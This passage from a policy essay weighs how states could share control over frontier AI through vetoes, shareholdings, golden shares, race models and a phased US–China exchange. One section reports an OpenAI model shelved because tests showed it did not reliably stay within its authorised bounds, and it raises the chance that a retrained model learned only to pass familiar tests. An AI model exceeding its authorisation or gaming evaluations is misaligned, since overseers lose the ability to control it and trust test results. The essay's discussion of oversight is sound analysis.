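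Baruch was right that a state which can veto its own punishment isn't really bound. The Soviet objection was also reasonable, because Western states and their friends could outvote Moscow in the new body while the United States held the world's only atomic weapons. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought the fight over the veto was unnecessary. In his view, if a great power broke the agreement, the others would see it as a warning of war and respond accordingly, whatever the voting rules.

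MacAskill's draft would let the United States block a finding that it had broken the treaty, because enforcement is a major decision. This is the flaw that Baruch was trying to remove. One remedy is to exclude the accused state from that vote. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not from votes on sanctions or force. In MacAskill's project, six of the eight remaining founders could then make the finding. They would still need some way to act on it, and the accused state would have half the project's computers on its territory.

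A lagging state should therefore ask for a veto over what the project does next and, separately, the right to vote on suspected breaches without the suspected state taking part. The leader will want the same protection against the lagging state.

### Buying shares instead

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a way to share control without a new international body. One or more companies would develop AGI, and foreign governments and citizens could buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government could block the development or deployment of a model but would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto", since both the company and the host government would have to consent.

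The company and its host government both have power over development decisions, but the host government has much more. In June 2026 Washington took two Anthropic models offline in a day against the company's wishes. A company is in a weaker position when it refuses Washington because, as Bostrom points out, the government can use the Defense Production Act to make it accept and prioritise official orders. A foreign government has neither the company's power nor the host's. If the company and its host both want a training run, shareholders abroad can't stop it.

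Shareholders elect directors but don't normally vote on what the company builds. Their share of the votes may also be much smaller than their share of the company. Bostrom describes three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose 99% of a company's shares carry one vote each and founders hold the other 1% in shares with 1,000 votes. A state that bought 20% of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would let countries that sign up to rules on responsible AI buy shares with more votes. But American reviewers of foreign investment can cap foreign holdings and restrict what foreign investors may vote on or learn.

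The main argument for shares is that they rely on established property law, which courts, investors and politicians already understand. If influential people in many countries own part of the company, they will resist an attempt to seize it. Bostrom accepts that owning shares isn't enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own AI projects, though it might make those projects less urgent. Those rivals have some reason to hesitate to rely on shares, because Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and shares in an American company would be at least as easy to freeze.

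A board seat gives a government less control than it seems to. Suppose France appoints an official to the board of an American AI company registered in Delaware, as most large ones are. He owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole. If a release would make the company richer but expose French hospitals to cyberattack, he can't vote against it simply because France wants him to. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That would give the French director more room to object, but it wouldn't allow him to put one government first.

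A director appointed by a foreign government would have trouble even reporting back to it. Directors have to keep company secrets, and under US law, describing controlled technology to a foreign ministry can count as exporting it.

A consent right attached to a share avoids most of this, because shareholders can generally vote in their own interest. A state that could get either a consent right or a board seat, but not both, should prefer the consent right. If it could get both, its director would be more useful for hearing about decisions early than for voting on them, provided the company and Washington let him pass on what he heard.

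### What company boards have managed to stop

OpenAI's board once had about as much formal power over a frontier developer as any body has held. It ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

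One of those directors, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so it had lacked information as well as the power to make its decision last. Dismissing a popular chief executive is much more drastic than blocking a model, and the staff might have accepted a narrower decision. Still, the directors had authority over only one company, and its staff could leave within a week for another that had the computers they needed for their work.

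At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have sidelined the non-profit's board altogether. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, recounts how two state attorneys general blocked it. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published in October 2025, the non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors. The non-profit's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair isn't on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

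Under the published terms, the power to halt a release doesn't depend, at least on paper, on the size of the non-profit's shareholding. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, pointed out that the non-profit had kept only about 26% of the company, and presumed that it had lost much of its control too. The overlap between the two boards, which Whitmer's interview takes up, is a better reason to doubt that control. The boards have almost the same members, so most of the people who would have to overrule the company also run it. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the terms spell out only a power to halt releases.

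Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it to elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees don't make decisions about models, so their influence over a particular training run depends on the judgement of directors they may have elected years earlier. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

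The closest precedent for a veto over listed decisions is the US government's "golden share" in US Steel, a single share that pays no dividend but carries special rights. The government received it when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the administration objected.

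Unlike OpenAI's 2023 board, the holder of the golden share has a written list of powers, can act in its own interest, and can't be dismissed by anyone at the company. But the share also works because its holder governs the country where the plants are. If France held a golden share in OpenAI, it would depend on American courts to enforce its rights and, in a national security dispute, on the American president not to override them.

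The commitments that AI companies made in September 2026 are looser than any of these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Either company could withdraw its pledge. Evaluators who work inside a company could give an allied veto holder the early warning it needs, but not if they report only to the company or to Washington.

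On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor and a committee might make it harder for a company to hide a problem from its own board, but the accord gives no foreign government a vote.

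### A model that fails its tests

The day before the signing, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Suppose Britain had held a veto over OpenAI's models at the time.

If the veto had covered only public release, Britain would have had nothing to decide, because OpenAI had already called off the release. The veto would also have needed to cover the three questions still open: whether OpenAI's staff could keep using the model, whether it could help train a successor, and whether US agencies could have it.

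It would also have needed to know about the failed tests before a newspaper did, and in some detail, because "unreliable" could describe a model that strays on one task in ten or one in a thousand, which are very different problems. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about 300 tasks if the model fails on 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it fails on 0.1%. Some of these tasks take an AI agent hours. Britain's AI Security Institute could run the tests, but it would need access to the model, plenty of computing power and probably several weeks.

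Next, suppose OpenAI retrains the model and reports that it now passes. Britain would want fresh tests that the company hadn't seen, in case the model had learned to do well only on the old ones. If OpenAI could release the model whenever Britain missed a deadline to respond, it could wait out the deadline while the institute was still working. Requiring Britain's explicit approval would let Britain take as long as it liked, and OpenAI would complain, with some justification, that a foreign agency was setting its release dates.

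British officials couldn't lose their jobs for refusing, as a director might, but the US government could put pressure on Britain over trade or intelligence. The model's weights would stay on American computers, and if OpenAI kept using the model internally, Britain would find out only from the company's records or from someone inside it.

OpenAI stopped on its own, which makes this an easy case in one respect. A veto matters more when the company and its government both want to go ahead, perhaps because a competitor is about to release something better.

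### The price of waiting

That pressure is real. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model led Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year, but since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. A 60-day review like Intelsat's would last longer than the typical model's time in the lead.

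The figure makes delay look more damaging than it is, for two reasons. It counts models, not companies, and a company sometimes overtakes its own model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro followed o3. The progress at stake is also small. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points every seven weeks, which is within the margin of error for a single model (the 90% range for OpenAI's o1 is 140.9 to 143.7). Even so, a company that holds back a finished model for two months may lose customers to a rival whose model is barely better.

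A leading state can tolerate a longer delay than any of its companies can. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. If a 60-day review applied to every American developer, none would lose its place to another, and the country would still be ahead of China, though its smallest lead would shrink from four months to about two. If the review applied to a single company, that company would lose customers to its American competitors, and the state holding the veto would gain little because those competitors would not be slowed.

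The effect of a review also depends on which step it delays. A two-month review before release makes each model two months late without slowing the research behind it. A review before each training run can slow everything that follows. Suppose a developer normally releases a new generation every four months, and a two-month review has to finish before the next run can start. Each generation then takes six months, and progress falls by a third, from 14 points a year to about 9. A rival seven months behind that kept up its old pace would catch up in about 21 months.

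Vetoes over training and internal use would best protect a lagging state, but they would also delay the leader most. Reviewers could shorten the delay by working alongside the company's own testers from the start instead of waiting for a finished report. Embedded evaluators might be most useful here, if the leading state allowed some of them to report to someone else.

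## When a leading state would agree, with whom and in what order

A leading state that expects to win an AI race may see no reason to accept a veto that slows its progress by a third. It will agree only if the whole bargain looks better than racing, which depends on its chances of winning and how dangerous it thinks the race would be.

### What racing is worth to the leader

The two-player model that Aarne and Petrie use to ask when a state would break an agreement can also show when a leader would join one. In their notation, an agreement holds as long as

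U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The left-hand side is the value a state can expect from defecting, and the 1 is the value to it of an equal agreement. U(W) is the value of winning a race, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is the first defector's chance of winning.

In the earlier example, U(W) was 1.5 and P(doom) was 0.1, so the agreement held while P(W|D) was below 0.74.

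Getting the leader to join an agreement is harder than keeping it in one, because it starts ahead. If it puts its chance of winning at 80%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, while an equal agreement is worth only 1. It would therefore need an offer worth more than 1.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could make up the difference with concessions.

There is room for such a deal. A race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the laggard, so together the two states expect 1.35 from racing and 2 from an agreement. If the states can transfer value between them without loss, the leader could insist on 1.5 and leave the laggard 0.5, and both would do better than by racing. The commitment problem arises again here, because the laggard would have to believe that the terms would last.

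The result is sensitive to U(W). Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. For a state content with what it has, U(W) would be near 1. For a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, it might be anywhere from 2 to 10. At 2, an 80% favourite would expect 1.44 from racing. The 10% risk of catastrophe that Aarne and Petrie assume draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the leader will act on its own officials' estimate, and with U(W) at 1.5, an 80% favourite would prefer an equal agreement only if its officials put the risk above about 17%.

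At some level of risk, racing stops being worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, but the printed formula gives 67%. When U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75% and the printed formula gives 25%, which makes an ambitious state look much easier to restrain than it is.

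The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If defeat were worth 0.3, racing would be worth about 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the laggard, and both would demand more from a deal. The model has only two players, each of which either complies or defects, and any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection or run a small forbidden experiment, and its partner might tolerate it.

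### Trading discoveries for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit and has a small chance of completing "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states.

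Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state cheats, the bargain ends and both do what they would have done without it, which is usually to race. The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition from the laggard and with fewer accidents, while the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research.

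Sharing discoveries can work where paying cash fails. If the leader paid cash, each new discovery would widen the gap until the laggard was too far behind to race, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing earlier. The leader would foresee that and stop paying earlier still, and so on back to the start, so they would never make the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager find that cash is most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. In some other cases, cash works and sharing doesn't.

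Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap and the value of ordinary discoveries. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, and the laggard may give up even without a deal. If they are worth a moderate amount and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the bargain may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In the paper's example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning. The bargain then works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the bargain fails whatever the size of the gap.

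Higher stakes can, surprisingly, make a leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager lowered the harm of losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share, however large or small its lead, because it no longer feared a close rival enough.

Nobody knows how many of these "discoveries" separate the United States from China, so the example can't show whether the present gap is the right size. As a practical substitute, Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader hand over all its research up to a certain date. They also find that the bargain works only if each discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. That favours negotiating early, since a leader that thinks it is a few months from the breakthrough has little reason to keep sharing.

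The bargain can sometimes hold even when one side is able to cheat in secret. In one extension, the laggard can do secret research but has no reason to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely to expose the work. In another, the leader can conceal its discoveries, so the two sides agree on deliveries at fixed intervals. A long run without discoveries can then end the deal, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader has nothing new to share or is cheating. Neither extension covers the case where both sides can hide things at once.

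Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but states without the bomb objected that they would get nothing in return. The final text of 1968 also promised them peaceful nuclear technology. By an American estimate, several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to offer them something. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Swango (2014), whom Stafford and Trager cite, rejects this account. He argues that Washington had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it also shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Security guarantees also played a part, so the case doesn't show how much the offer of technology alone restrained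 states.

The bargain is weakest at its end, when the leader keeps the last discovery and the laggard suffers the consequences of losing from then on. The laggard accepts this because it would probably have lost anyway. But a state that fears what the leader will do after the breakthrough would still need a control right that lasts beyond it.

### What allies can offer

America's allies have little frontier AI to give up, but MacAskill's note for Forethought says they have other things Washington needs, including a secure supply of chips. The chip industry depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries could promise to serve an American-led project before other customers, expand production for it, and refuse to supply states that stay outside. MacAskill leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, out of the founding group to make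 China more likely to take part.

Allies also supply talent. Foreign researchers may become reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave their own countries powerless. MacAskill thinks a shared project might attract more of the best American researchers too, and make them more willing to put up with strict security.

Saving money is a fairly weak reason for a leading state to share control, unless costs rise enormously. Under MacAskill's plan, the eight allied founders would pay 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that the leading cluster of AI chips will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which would make the allies' share about $3 billion. It forecast that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would raise the allies'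 share to $150 billion. *Blueprint* warns that its cost figures are unreliable, and some of the forecasts it cites are far higher.

Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China, bar their citizens from American projects, or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that this seems unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and might leave them powerless. He adds that the threats needn't be very credible, because his plan asks little of Washington. The allies would therefore be using their strongest leverage to get a project in which the United States still made most of the decisions. Washington could also threaten them in return, as the June directive showed.

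### A check on one government or one faction

Some people in the leading state may want to share control because they distrust whoever would hold it alone. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its board would decide what values the AI follows and whose orders it obeys. If AI improved very quickly, whoever controlled the board might be able to disarm other states and stop them from building rival systems. They consider this scenario speculative, and it depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project.

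They use a rough calculation to illustrate the benefit of involving several governments. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If one leader can take over the project, the risk is 20%. If four leaders must conspire, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The exponent is the number of leaders who have to cooperate, which can be much smaller than the number of members. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could take most decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions is still 20%. The calculation also assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to the essay, objects that people often agree more with some foreigners than with their compatriots, so one political movement might win power in several member states. If there is a 5% chance of this happening in enough member states, the risk can't fall below 5%, however many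 countries join.

This motive is strongest for people who expect to lose power. A ruling party that may lose the next election has reason to prefer a project that its successor can't fully control, and legislators may prefer one that the president can't fully control. But the leader negotiating the agreement might expect to stay in office and want the power for himself, which would give him the opposite incentive.

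### Different offers for allies and rivals

The main risks of sharing control with allies are delay and theft. A project with nine governments may decide too slowly to keep up with competitors or deal with a dangerous model, and theft becomes more likely as more sites hold the weights. Both risks are lower if allies get votes and guaranteed use of the models while the weights stay in a few secure places. This would suit most allies, who mainly want to avoid being cut off or outvoted.

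A rival can offer something more valuable by agreeing to stop racing, but giving it power is riskier. An authoritarian government could use model weights for surveillance or repression, and the provider couldn't take them back. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore be reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal say, though they want all outsiders to receive major benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Without these, outsiders might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

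Giving an authoritarian government a veto is safer than giving it model weights. The government could use a veto over American training runs to demand concessions, but not to police its own citizens. A veto would also address its fear of the leading state's next model more directly. A limited veto, with ordinary services protected, is therefore a better offer to China than an unmonitored copy of the best American model.

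Paying a rival to stop may also encourage other states to speed up their programmes so that they get paid too. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard that is three discoveries behind gets nothing, but if it closes the gap to two, the leader will make a deal with it. The leader could base payments on each programme as it stood on some past date, though states that expected this would already have sped up.

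MacAskill's plan does not reward countries for having AI programmes. It would reserve 10% of equity for countries in good standing, dividing half of that equally among them and half by population. If every eligible country took part, China would get a stake of roughly 1% and would have to buy anything beyond that. This is reasonable for a country with no AI programme, but it gives China very little in return for its own.

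The order of the deals also matters. MacAskill wants the allies to form a coalition first, agree terms with Washington, and then invite others. Small groups negotiate faster, but an alliance also improves the leader's chances in a race. If it raises them from 70% to 80%, the value of racing to the United States rises from 0.945 to 1.08 on Aarne and Petrie's figures, and an equal agreement with China is no longer worth signing. To avoid this, the allies could make their chip commitments conditional on a standing offer to China, with its main terms fixed in advance.

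### One phased exchange

An exchange with a rival would have to begin with steps either side could reverse. The following is one possible sequence for the United States and China, though neither government has proposed it.

| Stage | The US gives | China gives | How they check | Held in escrow | After a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations (six months) | A list of its large data centres | The same | Site visits, electricity use, chip sales records | Nothing | The talks stop |
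| 2. Research for restraint (at least a year) | Research more than a year old, every quarter | No training runs above an agreed size | Inspectors, records of data leaving each cluster | Cash from both, in a third country | Deliveries stop, China may train again, and the cheat loses its deposit |
| 3. A model for longer restraint (yearly terms) | Its previous model on locked chips in China, and a cap on its own runs | A year's pause at a time, with most AI chips moved to monitored sites | The same checks, plus tests of the model | An encrypted copy of a newer US model | If the US cheated, China gets the key. If China cheated, the locked chips' licences lapse |
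| 4. Shared control (once suitable chips exist) | A right to refuse consent to its largest runs | Its separate frontier programme, part by part | Signed reports from the chips, inspectors | China's idle chips, under seal on its own soil | China unseals its chips, or loses its right of consent |

During the first two stages, China keeps its engineers and computers, so it can resume training if the United States stops sending research. The United States can't take back what it has sent, but it sends only research that is at least a year old.

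Small deliveries make cheating less attractive. Suppose states exchange deliveries every quarter, and each state loses 1 by making a delivery and gains 2 by receiving one. A state that withholds one delivery saves 1 but loses a net gain of 1 in every later quarter. If it values each quarter at 0.8 times the one before, those later gains are worth 4, so it does better by delivering. If it would lose 10 by making one delivery, it would do better by withholding it, unless it also lost a deposit of more than 6.

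A fixed last delivery would undermine the exchange, because a state would have nothing further to lose by withholding it. The exchange should therefore continue as long as the restraint does. An approaching breakthrough creates a similar problem, because the leader may expect not to need the agreement for much longer. If it valued each quarter at 0.4 of the one before, all the later gains together would be worth about 0.67 of one quarter's gain, and even a small delivery would be worth withholding. The escrow would have to grow as the breakthrough got closer.

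A state on the verge of dominance might not care about losing its cash, so the third stage puts a model in escrow. Before encrypting it, technicians from both countries would run the same tests on it and on the version that the American company sells, and record a digital fingerprint of the file. Several neutral states would hold shares of the key. The model would have to be replaced regularly, because an old one would soon be no more useful than models anyone can download for free. The tests couldn't show whether the company had a better model that it wasn't selling.

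Releasing the key cannot be undone, so the key-holders would need strong proof of a serious breach. Neither the accused nor the accuser should have a vote. Smaller breaches need milder responses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to win back trust. They also warn that finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

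By the fourth stage China would be giving up most of its ability to race, so it should first have refused consent to at least one American run and seen the refusal hold. Its sealed chips would preserve some bargaining power because China could break the seals and restart quickly, though the United States would quickly know. The chips would lose value every year as newer ones came out, so China would need to replace some of them or its threat to restart would weaken.

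Aarne and Petrie describe a cautious rollout in which the new restricted chips go first to data centres that only run approved models, and research moves onto them later. Owners might install only updates that loosen the rules, which would reassure a state that feared new restrictions aimed at it. But nobody could then tighten the rules after a new danger appeared, or force owners to fix a security flaw.

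The timetable is the biggest weakness. If chips that need approval from several parties are not widely used until the 2030s, the third stage would have to last for years, and AI might change too much in that time for a bargain based on last year's models to hold.

### If the allies build their own model

The allies could also build frontier models together without the United States. *Blueprint*, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that this is the only affordable way for mid-sized economies to reach the frontier without depending on the United States or China. Members would share the cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model. They would pool expert-labelled data and concentrate their staff in a few core sites.

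Computing power is the main obstacle. According to *Blueprint*, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would be a large improvement, but American capacity is growing too. *Blueprint* acknowledges that much of this hardware comes from American companies, so the project would need continued permission from the US government to buy it.

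Talent looks more promising. *Blueprint* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That overstates the talent these countries have now, because it includes people who left their home countries long ago and work for American companies. Some might return for a good salary and a project they believed in.

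| | Joining MacAskill's US-led project | Building jointly without the US |
|---|---|---|
| Allies' control | A minority of votes, with a right to block some major decisions | Full control, shared among themselves |
| The first model | As good as the best American one | Probably behind for several years |
| Cost to the allies | 15% for the eight founders | All of it |
| What Washington could do | Seize the half of the computing on its soil | Stop selling them chips |

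MacAskill lists a rival allied programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats that might persuade Washington to negotiate. Even an unsuccessful attempt would leave the allies with more engineers, better data and some bargaining power. But a project that stayed many months behind might produce little beyond what its members could download for free. If it succeeded, any cap on AI training would need the consent of one more party, which would make an agreement between the United States and China harder to negotiate and easier to break.

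A country like Japan or Germany would probably do best to invest in joint computing and talent while negotiating for a place in an American project. The data centres could run open models if the joint project failed, and would make a threat to leave more credible.

### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

By the start of December 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI safety, but neither had publicly offered to share control. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue".

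On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Shared test methods would help with the third stage of the exchange above, when both sides must agree on what a model can do.

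President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. The next day Trump, who had previously resisted new limits on AI, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

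Bessent was a little more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. Each side also gives up little under the agreement, since both remain free to build any model they like.

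Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's use of advanced American chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind. A government that believes this will think it has a good chance of winning a race, and in Aarne and Petrie's model it would want a great deal in return for agreeing. Trump's comment that the technology "may be too super" suggests that he sees some danger in it, which would make an agreement more attractive.

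China can buy one older American chip, Nvidia's H200, under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few while it tried to develop its own. If that is why it ordered few, China places little value on second-best technology that keeps it dependent on the United States, and it might not accept year-old research in return for a pause either.

American policy was also moving away from MacAskill's proposal to put half of his project's computing outside the United States. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. Allies could still pay for their own data centres, but they would need American chips to fill them.

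Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up much of that meeting, because their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
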